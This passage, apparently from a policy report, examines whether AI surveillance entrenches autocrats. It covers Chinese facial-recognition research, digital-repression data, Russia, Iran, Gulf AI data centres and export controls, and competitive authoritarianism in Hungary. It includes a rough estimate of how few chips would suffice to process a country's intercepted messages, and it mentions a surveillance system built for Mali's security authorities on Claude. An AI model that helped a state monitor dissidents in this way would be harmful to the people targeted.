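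The best evidence that AI itself helps an autocracy comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The economists used a database of news reports to collect 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. They matched these episodes to government purchases from a list of 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition software. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

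They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy AI, comparing prefectures (the level of local government between a province and a county) quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity varies, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras at the same time.

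It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and his colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which officials don't control. When unrest is breaking out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture. The researchers used 18 weather measurements to estimate how much unrest to expect in each prefecture, then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest where the police already owned more AI.

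A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by a quarter, and a similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by about half. Cameras without AI made no difference. Neither did facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and banks, which counts against the idea that well-run cities buy more technology and also have fewer protests. The effect of police AI didn't depend on a prefecture's history of unrest or on how ambitious its leaders were.

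The estimate is imprecise, and in its simplest version the margin of error runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half. Prefectures that had accumulated more of both AI and cameras had somewhat more unrest in average weather, possibly because the police were buying more where tension was already growing. They had less unrest only when conditions strongly favoured protest. The study is therefore better evidence that AI reduces surges of unrest than that it lowers the total.

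Police departments also hired fewer officers in the year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small, measured case of AI reducing the number of people a ruler needs, though the departments still needed officers to act on what the software found.

The purchases also helped the firms. Within two years of winning a police contract that followed local unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and many of these were for commercial customers. Such firms were also about three times as likely to begin exporting, though very few exported at all. Repression in China may therefore help fund products that other autocrats can buy.

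Beraja and colleagues say they don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. Their data can't show whether AI has prolonged the Party's rule, because the Party governed every prefecture throughout the period. The data end in 2020, before protests against pandemic controls spread across the country.

### More arrests and less welfare

China's earlier surveillance systems used little AI, but they show what a government does when it learns more about its opponents. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, starts from a dictator's choice between spending money on public services to keep most people content and arresting the few who are ready to organise against him. Arrests are cheaper, but he has to know whom to arrest, and people who fear the police hide their opinions. Xu predicts that a ruler with better surveillance will arrest more opponents and spend less on public services.

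Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police system that the Chinese government began funding in 2001. Its first phase consisted mainly of population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring, and a later phase added street cameras. Because the government introduced the project in stages, he could compare counties that already had a system with those still waiting for one.

After the first phase, counties with a completed system spent 4% to 12% more on public security than the others, depending on the statistical method. In counties that installed the cameras, the small number of known political prisoners almost doubled. The average county had 0.13 a year, and the cameras added about 0.1.

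Welfare spending and farm investment grew more slowly in the counties with surveillance. The combined shortfall was about 60% larger than the increase in security spending, so it wasn't just money moved to the police. Counties with the new cameras also had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than they otherwise would have.

This result fits what Drago and Laine argued in reply to Eibl and Hertog, that rulers would have less reason to provide welfare once surveillance had removed the threat of revolt. But Xu limits his theory to stable dictatorships that don't depend on natural resources, so it may not apply to the oil states.

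The gap in political prisoners had closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most of the dissidents, which would mean the system had worked, or that people had learned to hide from the cameras, which would mean it was becoming less effective. He can't distinguish the two with his data.

Other research on China gives some support to the second. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that constant monitoring increases compliance partly by making people watch themselves and one another, but that the effect fades as they get used to the cameras and revise their estimates of the risk of disobeying. In *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, Chen and Zhan (2025) argue that people's reaction to surveillance depends on how intrusive it is and whether they know the state means it as a tool of control. They designed two survey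 experiments around this idea, with more than 2,000 respondents.

A tool that stops working after four years could still entrench a regime, but only if the state kept finding new tools faster than people adapted to the old ones.

### Digital repression and the survival of regimes

Only a comparison of many countries can show whether these tools keep regimes in power. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) makes one for 2001 to 2017. Frantz and Wright had also helped compile the data on regime breakdowns that gave the 4.9% yearly rate. The paper measures digital repression by combining expert ratings of six practices: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and replacing foreign platforms with state-controlled ones.

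Autocrats have concentrated on protest because it has become a more common cause of regime collapse. Coups ended about a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16%. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended only 9% and protests 23%. Elections also ended 23%, and many of them were held in response to protests. Surveillance of the population may therefore be more useful to a modern ruler than one would expect from the older record of coups.

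When a dictatorship increased its digital repression by a little over one standard deviation, the chance of any protest in the following year fell by four to six percentage points. The average chance was 58%. Violent repression, including torture and political killings, rose at the same time. The researchers infer that digital tools help the police choose victims rather than replacing violence. In Egypt, hackers working for the government put software on dissidents' phones to read their messages and track their movements, and the police arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

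Regimes with more digital repression were less likely to fall. An increase of a little over one standard deviation was associated with a yearly risk of falling about 1.3 percentage points lower, compared with an average of 3.7%. If digital repression caused the difference, it would roughly double a regime's chance of lasting fifty years, from 15% at a yearly risk of 3.7% to 30% at 2.4%.

There are good reasons to doubt that digital repression has made autocratic regimes safer. The link between digital repression and regime survival was no longer statistically significant when Frantz and colleagues used other standard methods. It also depends on comparing different countries. China and Mozambique differ in their wealth, ruling parties and armies as well as in their censorship, and any of these could explain why one regime is safer. When the researchers compared each regime only with itself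 over time, an increase in digital repression had almost no effect on its risk of falling.

That doesn't rule out a modest effect, because a small change in risk would be hard to detect with only 41 collapses in the data. The data also end in 2017. *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2025) is a new dataset covering 2005 to 2024, so researchers could now repeat the test with more recent collapses.

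Owning the technology also doesn't determine how a regime uses it. Daminov, a researcher at Central European University, compared 83 non-democratic regimes and noted that some technologically advanced autocracies seldom use covert repression, while some poorly equipped ones use it far more.

### How much of this is due to AI

None of the six practices that Frantz and her colleagues measured requires AI. A government can shut down the internet by ordering telephone companies to do it, which is probably why Eritrea and Tajikistan score higher for digital repression than their technical capacity would suggest. AI can make censorship and monitoring cheaper, but the ratings don't distinguish censorship done with AI from censorship done by clerks.

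Simple databases can also do a great deal of harm. In 2004 the Venezuelan government obtained the names of several million people who had signed petitions for a vote to remove Hugo Chávez from office, and gave officials a program to look them up. Research that Xu cites found that those listed lost about 5% of their earnings. The program didn't need machine learning, because people had already revealed their opinions by signing.

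Informers also worked without AI, but they required a huge organization. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one spy for every 66 citizens. Most dictatorships couldn't recruit and supervise so many people, and Xu adds that a large spying bureaucracy damages trust and the economy and may itself threaten the ruler. Digital systems avoid some of these problems, and a poor regime that could never have built a Stasi may now be able to buy one that does part of the same work.

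Of the studies here, only the Chinese one isolates the effect of AI, and it covers only facial recognition in one country. None of them measures how AI that reads messages or writes propaganda affects unrest.

### Russia

Russia uses facial recognition for political control even when nobody is protesting, for example to arrest past protesters before public holidays. But its government also relies on many other tools. Russia's digital repression was only moderate between 2000 and 2017 on Frantz and colleagues' scale. The government flooded the internet with favourable stories and conflicting accounts of events rather than blocking everything. It also shut down mobile internet in selected areas during protests in Moscow in the summer of 2019.

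After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russian police detained thousands of anti-war protesters, and a new law made it a crime to spread what the state calls false information about the army. Protests then dwindled. Cameras may have contributed, but people also had good reason to fear long prison sentences, and many of the government's opponents left the country. Nobody has separated these causes for Russia the way the study of China did using the weather.

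Russia depends less on foreigners for the software than for the hardware. In an American government ranking of facial recognition accuracy that Beraja and colleagues cite, Chinese and Russian firms held five of the top ten places. But Russia doesn't make advanced chips, and the United States and its allies have restricted sales of them to Russia since the invasion of Ukraine. The restrictions probably hold back Russian chatbots and other large models more than they hold back the police, since matching a face against a database takes much less computing power than training a frontier model.

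To get the most capable AI, Russia could download Chinese models, but it would still need enough chips to run them, and China would decide which models to publish next. If the Russian government came to depend on Chinese AI for policing, China would gain some influence over the government's security.

The most serious armed challenge to Vladimir Putin in recent years came from Yevgeny Prigozhin, who ran the Wagner mercenary company, rather than from protesters. In June 2023 Prigozhin seized the army's headquarters in Rostov and sent a column towards Moscow, but turned it back after a negotiated deal. He had been insulting the defence leadership in public for months, so Putin would have learned little from better surveillance. Putin lacked troops in the column's path who were willing and able to stop it.

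### Iran

Iran ranked twelfth for digital repression among the roughly 90 regimes that Frantz and colleagues scored, yet it faced protests every year from 2000 to 2017. This could mean that digital repression doesn't work, or that the government used it heavily because it faced so many protests.

In November 2019 Iran's government responded to widespread protests by shutting down the internet across the country. A shutdown makes it harder for people to organise and to show the outside world what the police are doing. It also disrupts banks and businesses, so a long one damages the economy. Security forces killed hundreds of people during the protests, and the shutdown made it easier to use force unseen. It would therefore be misleading to credit either the shutdown or the violence alone with ending the unrest.

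In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman, died after Iran's morality police arrested her over her headscarf. Protests over her death lasted for months, and security forces again killed hundreds of people. In April 2023 the police announced that they would use cameras in public places to identify women without headscarves and send them warnings. The largest protests had already ended by then, so the camera programme can't explain why they stopped.

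Cameras change how a government can enforce a rule like Iran's headscarf law. Arresting a woman in the street takes several officers and can start a riot, as Iran's government had just learned. A warning sent to her phone requires no officers at the scene and gives a crowd nothing to gather around. A ruler who can punish people one at a time may avoid the confrontations that bring thousands of others into the streets. But many Iranian women kept appearing in public without headscarves, so cameras made the law easier to enforce without securing obedience to it.

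### Autocrats who fell anyway

Several rulers with extensive digital controls have lost power. The table lists the regimes that had fallen by the end of 2024 among the 20 with the highest average scores for digital repression between 2000 and 2017, according to Frantz and colleagues.

| Regime | Rank for digital repression | Fell | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia under Ben Ali | 3 | 2011 | Mass protests |
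| Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 10 | 2003 | An American-led invasion |
| Sudan under Omar al-Bashir | 11 | 2019 | Months of protests, after which his generals removed him |
| Bangladesh under Sheikh Hasina | 14 | 2024 | A student-led uprising |
| Syria under the Asads | 19 | 2024 | A rebel offensive |
| Egypt under Hosni Mubarak | 20 | 2011 | Mass protests, after which the generals took over |

The six falls among these regimes since 2001 amount to a rate of about 1.5% a year. That is well below the 3.8% for all the dictatorships that Frantz and her colleagues studied, although their figure leaves out foreign invasions and stops in 2017. Digital repression may not explain the difference, because the regimes that survived include the monarchies of Saudi Arabia, Oman and the United Arab Emirates and the ruling parties of China, Cuba and North Korea. Regimes of these kinds lasted a long time before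 the internet existed.

Sheikh Hasina had governed Bangladesh since 2009, and Frantz and colleagues date its autocracy from 2014. In July 2024 students protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for the descendants of veterans. The government cut off the internet for days, and the police and the ruling party's supporters killed hundreds of people. The shutdown interrupted the students' communications but did not end their anger, and the violence added to it. The protesters returned in greater numbers and demanded Hasina's resignation. Army commanders decided that their soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, and on 5 August Hasina fled to India.

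Frantz and colleagues cite a study by Gohdes which found that Syria's government used deadly violence more precisely against its opponents where it could monitor the internet, and more indiscriminately where it couldn't. Russia, Iran and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah also did much to keep Bashar al-Asad in power after the uprising of 2011, but by late 2024 all three were weakened or occupied elsewhere. Rebels attacked on 27 November, the army gave way in one city after another, and Asad fled to Moscow on 8 December.

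In October 2025, after young people in Madagascar protested over water and power cuts, an elite army unit removed President Rajoelina. He is a less clear case than Asad because he had won elections, but soldiers again decided the outcome.

Except in Iraq, where the regime lost to a foreign army, these rulers needed soldiers to defend them at the end, and the soldiers would not or could not. Better facial recognition would not have defended them. Surveillance might still have helped earlier, by stopping the protests from growing or by exposing disloyal commanders. Xu suggests that surveillance could also make a ruler less dependent on the army, and so less vulnerable to a military takeover, but he leaves this for future research. The studies of China and of digital repression measured unrest, arrests, spending and survival, but did not test whether surveillance keeps soldiers loyal.

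## AI data centres in the Gulf monarchies

Most of the surveillance tools that researchers have studied need little computing power, but since 2025 the rulers of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar have been acquiring data centres large enough to run frontier AI, and perhaps to train it. None of the three countries holds an election that could remove its ruler. If frontier AI entrenches autocrats, the effect should be easiest to find in these countries, provided that the rulers, rather than their American suppliers, control the machines.

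### What the three states are building

In May 2025 Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, unveiled a site in Abu Dhabi that would draw five gigawatts (GW) of power, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. It would be the largest AI data-centre site outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1 GW cluster of AI chips costing about $30 billion. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI to operate new AI cluster in Abu Dhabi's Stargate UAE project*, G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will run it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. Microsoft has its own data centres in the country and a $1.5 billion stake in G42,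 and its president, Brad Smith, has joined G42's board.

Saudi Arabia launched a state AI company, Humain, in the same month. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) reports that Aramco, the national oil company, has paid $2.6 billion for 49% of it and that the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, keeps the other 51%. Qatar came last, on 23 November 2026, when the US government approved the sale of 300,000 advanced chips for use there, some of them by QAI, the state's AI company.

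Most of the announced capacity doesn't exist yet.

| Project | Planned | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW | Only the first phase is under construction |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | 1 GW | First 200 megawatts (MW) almost finished in October |
| Humain, all sites | 1.7 GW in 2027, 3 GW by 2030, more than 6 GW by 2034 | AMD systems running; the first 14 MW of a new Nvidia order due by the end of the year |
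| Oxagon, a Humain site on the Red Sea | 360 MW in the first phase | 100 MW under construction, with a first tenant due in late 2027 |
| Qatar | 300,000 chips | American approval |

According to The National's opinion article *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), all the data centres in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average draw of about 340 MW. The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would raise that by more than half. The full campus would need a quarter as much electricity as the whole country now uses, and the government would have to build the power stations first.

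### Chips and the conditions attached to them

The Biden administration blocked most large sales of AI chips to the Gulf because it feared they would end up in China. Microsoft, one of the few companies to get licences in that period, built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration allowed it to send the equivalent of 60,400 more.

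Two months later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised two of the Gulf's own companies, G42 and Humain, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That is a small number for projects of this size. According to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a gigawatt of capacity takes roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would fill about 70 MW.

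The limits have since loosened. In July 2026 the United States made it easier to export AI chips, some military goods and satellites to the UAE, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). The UAE can import advanced chips without individual licences until about April 2027. Qatar's allowance is more than eight times as large as either of the 2025 allowances.

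The Commerce Department made the 2025 licences conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not publish those requirements. Mohammed Soliman, who wrote the Middle East Institute's memo and supports the deals, wants them published, mainly so that investors know what to expect. Outsiders could then also see whether the conditions restrict what a Gulf police force may do with the chips.

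The public rules concern China. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a regulation on renting out American chips, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) summarises. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide a company headquartered in China or another restricted country with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is a low threshold. The regulation doesn't apply to a Gulf interior ministry, because the restricted countries are mostly those under an American arms embargo and don't include the three monarchies.

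A binding agreement between Microsoft and G42, drawn up in consultation with both governments, goes further. Microsoft says it covers cybersecurity, export controls, data protection, "responsible AI" and customer identity checks. These terms could include a ban on political surveillance, but it isn't clear from Microsoft's summary whether they do.

### The war with Iran

The war that began in February 2026 showed that these sites are vulnerable. Iran responded to American and Israeli air strikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March it damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April the Iranian military published a video that showed a map of Stargate UAE and named it as a possible target.

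According to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, Emirati officials now expect to replace the single campus with a network of data centres across the country. They are considering putting some centres underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The first phase is going ahead on the original site near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and an executive quoted in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* said it "never stopped" during the war.

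A dispersed Emirati network of chips would be safer from missiles, but it would be better suited to running AI models than to training them. The largest training runs work best when the chips are close together, while a company can serve millions of users from many separate sites.

### Running frontier AI and building it

Building a frontier model takes expert researchers, a great deal of data, methods refined over several generations of models, and a very large cluster. Running one takes only the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produces) and enough chips to serve its users. Hosting a data centre puts chips on a government's territory but doesn't give the government the weights of the models that run there or the knowledge of how to make better ones. Humain offers an Arabic-language model and Emirati institutes have published several of their own, but none is at the frontier.

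The Gulf rulers would therefore depend on others for the best AI even if every planned data centre were built. This dependence limits the danger they pose abroad more than the danger to their own subjects, since a government can monitor its population with a model that is a year or two out of date.

### Who owns the machines, and whom they serve

How much a ruler can do with a data centre depends on who owns the chips and who operates them.

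| Arrangement | Who owns and runs it | What the local ruler can do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's data centres in the UAE | Microsoft | Buy services on Microsoft's terms |
| Stargate UAE | G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle run it | Buy services, and control the site, its power supply and its guards |
| Up to 200,000 of Qatar's chips | American companies own the data centres | Buy services, and control access to the territory |
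| Humain's own cloud, and QAI's share of Qatar's chips | State companies | Run any model they can download, with no foreign operator watching |

State companies will get a minority of the chips. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) reports that they will receive about a third under Qatar's deal. Humain's latest plan with Nvidia covers up to 84 MW, of which an unnamed American customer will take 50, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). At Oxagon, the foreign cloud company Nebius has a preliminary agreement for half of the first 100 MW. Press reports in May 2025 described a draft agreement that would reserve a fifth of the UAE's imported chips for G42.

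These companies also sell to private customers, so the share serving the government is probably smaller still. But even a small share can be large in absolute terms. If each chip needs 2 to 3.5 kW, as Humain's orders imply, QAI's 100,000 chips would draw 200 to 350 MW, as much as the UAE's entire data-centre industry in 2025.

### What a ruler gains beyond ordinary cloud access

A surveillance system would need only a small share of this computing power, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has 10 million residents, each of whom writes and speaks 10,000 words a day on channels that the state can intercept, for a total of 100 billion words a day. If one chip running a mid-sized model can process 4,000 words a second, or about 350 million a day, about 290 chips could process everything. That is less than 1% of the 35,000 chips that Washington licensed to G42. A system with ten times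 as many chips, to cover camera footage and recheck suspicious messages, would still use less than a tenth of the licensed chips.

A few hundred chips would already be enough for this surveillance, and a ruler could buy or rent that many without hosting a data centre campus. The consultant to Mali's security authorities built his system on Claude without a national data centre. The planned gigawatts are therefore poor evidence that Gulf surveillance will become much more effective, because the shortage is of access to private messages and of officers to act on the results.

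Hosting data centres does give a government some advantages. Intelligence agencies are reluctant to send their files to a foreign company's servers, and domestic chips remove that obstacle. If a state company runs a downloaded model on its own chips, no AI provider can close its account. Reading messages takes few chips, but using AI to do most of the work of ministries, courts and police headquarters would take capacity on the scale that the Gulf states are planning.

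The UAE has begun to bring AI into its government. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Abu Dhabi include work for the public sector. Microsoft is helping to train 120,000 government employees to use AI. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says that the finished Stargate UAE could connect every government agency to the most advanced models. Democracies buy services like these too. They would matter for entrenchment if AI replaced people who might otherwise refuse an order, but nobody has yet shown this happening in the Gulf.

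### Who could cut it off

The United States can stop new chips from arriving, for example by letting the UAE's licence-free access lapse in April 2027. This would hurt more each year as faster chips appeared. But Washington can't take back chips that are already in the country, and AI companies can't take back models that a state company has already downloaded, though they can withhold their newest ones.

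The companies that operate sites such as Stargate UAE could shut them down, at least until the host government locked them out. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, the Emirati government's head of cybersecurity, said in Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) that data centres must be secured "as sovereign assets" and that protection must extend to every vendor with remote access. He was talking about defence against attack, but a government that controls vendors' remote access can also prevent them from switching anything off.

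Suppliers may not want to use the power they have. Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, and it can't move the buildings. If it discovered that a security agency was using its services to track dissidents, it would have to weigh closing the account against the risk to that investment. A company that had only sold the agency a subscription could be stricter because it would have less to lose.

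### Expropriation and quiet use

Amodei ranks non-democratic countries that host data centres third among the actors he worries about, and fears that such a government might seize the machines. If Emirati troops took over Stargate UAE, they would hold the buildings and perhaps 100,000 chips, but they would have OpenAI's models only if the weights were stored there and they could decrypt them. Otherwise they would have to load models that anyone can download, which G42 could run on its own chips without a seizure.

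If the UAE seized the data centres, it would lose its supply of new chips and engineers' help with the old ones. Its investments in America could face retaliation, and it would antagonise the United States, whose forces help protect it from Iran. A ruler who wants to stay in power at home gains almost as much by using the data centres quietly, as a paying customer or through a state company, and risks far less.

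Gulf rulers would have more reason to expropriate data centres if AI became as powerful as Amodei expects, with each of a model's many copies working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A ruler who seized such a model and the chips to run it might believe he no longer needed American protection. The danger therefore depends on how large the sites become and whether companies keep the weights of their best models there. Companies could reduce the danger by storing those weights elsewhere, but the sites would then be less useful to them.

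### Why governments and companies want the deals

Soliman defends the deals as a way to compete with China. He thinks that the country with the most computing power will lead in AI, that the United States can outbuild China only with foreign partners, and that Gulf states buying American chips will tie themselves to American technology. In return for chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI links with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Yousef Al Otaiba, its ambassador in Washington, says in The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) that the licences reflect confidence between the two governments.

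The claim about leverage is well supported where China is concerned, because the UAE changed its policy. It is less reassuring for Emiratis, because Washington has used its leverage to exclude China and win investment, and no published term of any of the deals requires political rights. Chip sales could even give the United States a reason to stay silent about repression.

OpenAI says in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the partnership will help allies use AI safely, strengthen American infrastructure with Emirati money, and provide computing power within a 2,000-mile radius that includes up to half of the world's population. It describes the wider programme as "rooted in democratic values", although the UAE is an absolute monarchy. Microsoft stresses that it is spending its $15.2 billion in the UAE and did not raise the money there.

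Amodei defended taking Gulf money in a message to Anthropic's staff that *Wired* published in July 2025. He wrote that the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that without it Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier. He disliked enriching dictators but thought it impractical to run a business that never benefited a bad person. He still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, arguing that authoritarian governments could use them for military advantage.

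### Rent, and influence over the laboratories

Drago and Laine's argument about states that live on rent seems to fit the Gulf better than anywhere else, since its governments already depend on it. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, presents AI services as a future export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Assuming that hosting data centres earns $1.5 million a year per megawatt, the full 5 GW campus would bring in only $7.5 billion a year, under 2% of the UAE's economy of more than $500 billion. Selling AI services would earn several times more, but the state would have to keep buying new chips.

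At present, oil money supports the AI companies. Aramco's purchase price implies that Humain is worth about $5 billion, a tiny fraction of Aramco's own value. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes more state financing in November. Jesse Marks, a consultant quoted by EnterpriseAM, says the Aramco purchase may mean that the kingdom is lining up its energy, finance and technology behind one industry. It may also mean that Humain is struggling to attract private investors, in which case the deal only moves risk from one state institution to another. Until such companies make a profit, they will not reduce the ruler's dependence on oil revenue.

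The Gulf monarchies' shares in AI companies could matter more than their rents. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that Sheikh Tahnoun chairs, invested in OpenAI in 2024 and was one of the first funders of Stargate in the United States. The Qatar Investment Authority joined a funding round for Anthropic in September 2025, and Emirati and Qatari funds have also bought shares in Elon Musk's xAI. Lee reports that funds in the region are discussing taking part in OpenAI's next funding round, which would raise $20 billion to $30 billion.

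Holdings of this size don't bring control. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, at which a fund that supplied the entire $30 billion would own about 2%. Such a stake is more likely to affect what a company is willing to do. Amodei warned his staff that the hope of future investment would give Gulf governments some soft power over Anthropic and make their other requests harder to refuse. He proposed taking the money and refusing if they asked. A company's ability to do that won't be tested until a large investor asks for something, and outsiders might never hear of it.

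### Whether these monarchies need AI to last

Geddes and her colleagues found that monarchies have a 2% risk of ending each year. At that rate, about one of the three monarchies would be expected to last another fifty years. If AI halved the risk, nearly two would be expected to last, and if it removed the risk entirely, all three would. Entrenchment in the Gulf could thus add at most two regimes, governing about 50 million people, to those that would have survived anyway.

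These rulers also had many of the advantages that AI is supposed to bring. Oil pays for the state, so they need little tax. About nine in ten residents of the UAE and Qatar are foreigners, who do most of the work and can be sent home, so citizens could not paralyse either country by going on strike. The political scientist Michael Herb has argued that Gulf dynasties survive because the ruling family shares the important ministries among its members, who then have good reason to settle their quarrels in private. Qatar's monarchy survived even when the crown prince deposed his father in 1995.

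AI might upset that arrangement. One member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family already controls its main AI company, chairs its AI investment fund and advises the president on security. If software made the other princes less necessary, the ruler would have less reason to share power with them, and they would have less reason to defend him. The regime could become narrower and more dependent on one man, and regimes of that type tend to fall with their leader.

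Oil revenue is the advantage these monarchies are most likely to lose. If it declined, they might have to tax their citizens and give them a say in return. Income from AI could let the rulers avoid this, but the rents estimated above are too small. Only a highly profitable AI industry would bring in enough, and none of the three countries has one.

Foreign protection may be worth more to the Gulf monarchies than income or surveillance. Iraq overran Kuwait in August 1990, and Kuwait's ruling family returned only because an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out. American companies with tens of billions of dollars at stake in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha would give Washington another reason to defend the rulers there. The companies' presence also gives Iran more targets, as it showed in March.

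## Regimes where entrenchment and seizure are the same process

The Gulf monarchs never had to win an election, so a monarch who used AI to stay in power would be entrenching the rule he already had. Many other rulers won a real election, then weakened the courts and the press, but still have to face the voters every few years. If such a ruler used AI to make himself irremovable, observers could reasonably call it either the entrenchment of an autocrat or the last step of a seizure.

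### Competitive authoritarianism

Political scientists call these regimes competitive authoritarian, a term from Levitsky and Way's *Elections Without Democracy* (2002). Their later book, *Competitive Authoritarianism*, defines them as civilian regimes with democratic institutions that people widely see as the main way to gain power, but where the incumbent abuses the state so much that opponents compete at a significant disadvantage. Such a regime violates at least one of three attributes of democracy, but unlike full authoritarianism, it leaves the opposition a legal route to power.

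| Attribute of democracy | Competitive authoritarian regime | Fully authoritarian regime |
|---|---|---|
| Free elections | The main challengers can run and campaign, and votes still matter despite some fraud or intimidation | Rulers regularly bar major candidates, prevent public campaigning, or falsify results so heavily that votes mean nothing |
| Civil liberties | Independent media and opposition parties work openly but face harassment, lawsuits and arrests | Much of the opposition works underground or in exile |
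| A reasonably level playing field | The incumbent's hold on money, media and the law seriously handicaps the opposition | The opposition has no legal contest to enter |

Every elected government has some advantage over its rivals, so Levitsky and Way set a high threshold. Taiwan's former ruling party could outspend its opponents by more than fifty to one. Under President Fujimori, Peru's intelligence service paid private television stations up to $1.5 million a month to limit their coverage of the opposition. Governments also practise what Levitsky and Way call legal repression, in which they selectively bring charges that can be technically correct. Russia jailed the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky on tax charges after he began to finance opposition groups in 2003.

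Levitsky and Way followed 35 regimes of this kind from the early 1990s. Some, such as Ghana and Mexico, became democracies, but most did not. By 2010, more than a dozen competitive authoritarian regimes had lasted at least 15 years. Countries with close ties to the West democratised. Elsewhere the outcome depended on how well organised the ruling party and the state were. Their 2020 update, *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, adds that such regimes had recently emerged in countries with strong democratic institutions.

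### Hungary, where the incumbent lost

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won a two-thirds majority in Hungary's 2010 election and used it to pass a new constitution and a new electoral law the following year. From 2022 his government held emergency powers to restrict basic rights by decree. In 2024 the authorities redrew more than a third of the single-member constituencies without using an independent body. Parliament also removed the limits on campaign spending. V-Dem's experts judged that Hungary had stopped being a democracy around 2018, but nothing resembling a coup happened that year, and no single day in this sequence marks a seizure of power.

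Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 to Tisza, which had become a serious force only two years earlier. Led by Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes a contest that closely fits Levitsky and Way's definition. Voters had a genuine choice, candidates campaigned freely, and observers gave positive assessments of nearly all the counts they watched. But the ruling party used public office and state companies for its campaign, public media favoured it, and members chosen by the governing parties dominated the election commission.

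None of those advantages needed AI. Fidesz did use AI heavily for propaganda. Political Capital, a Budapest research institute, found that Fidesz and its allies produced the great majority of the campaign's synthetic media. One realistic video, viewed about 1.5 million times on two party pages, showed a girl waiting for her father to return from a war, and then his capture and execution. In the institute's survey, 73% of social-media users had come across manipulative AI content about politics. More than a third of those people had been fooled by it, and another 52% weren't sure whether it was real. Yet the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, and 90% of respondents called political uses of such videos unacceptable. An analyst interviewed by Global Voices (2026) thought Fidesz had started using AI too early and too crudely.

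This is weak evidence about what AI propaganda can do in a closer race. Fidesz trailed by almost 20 points in the domestic list vote, so videos that won it two points would have made no visible difference. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won Turkey's 2023 presidential run-off by about four points, and the result would have been reversed if just over 2% of voters had switched sides.

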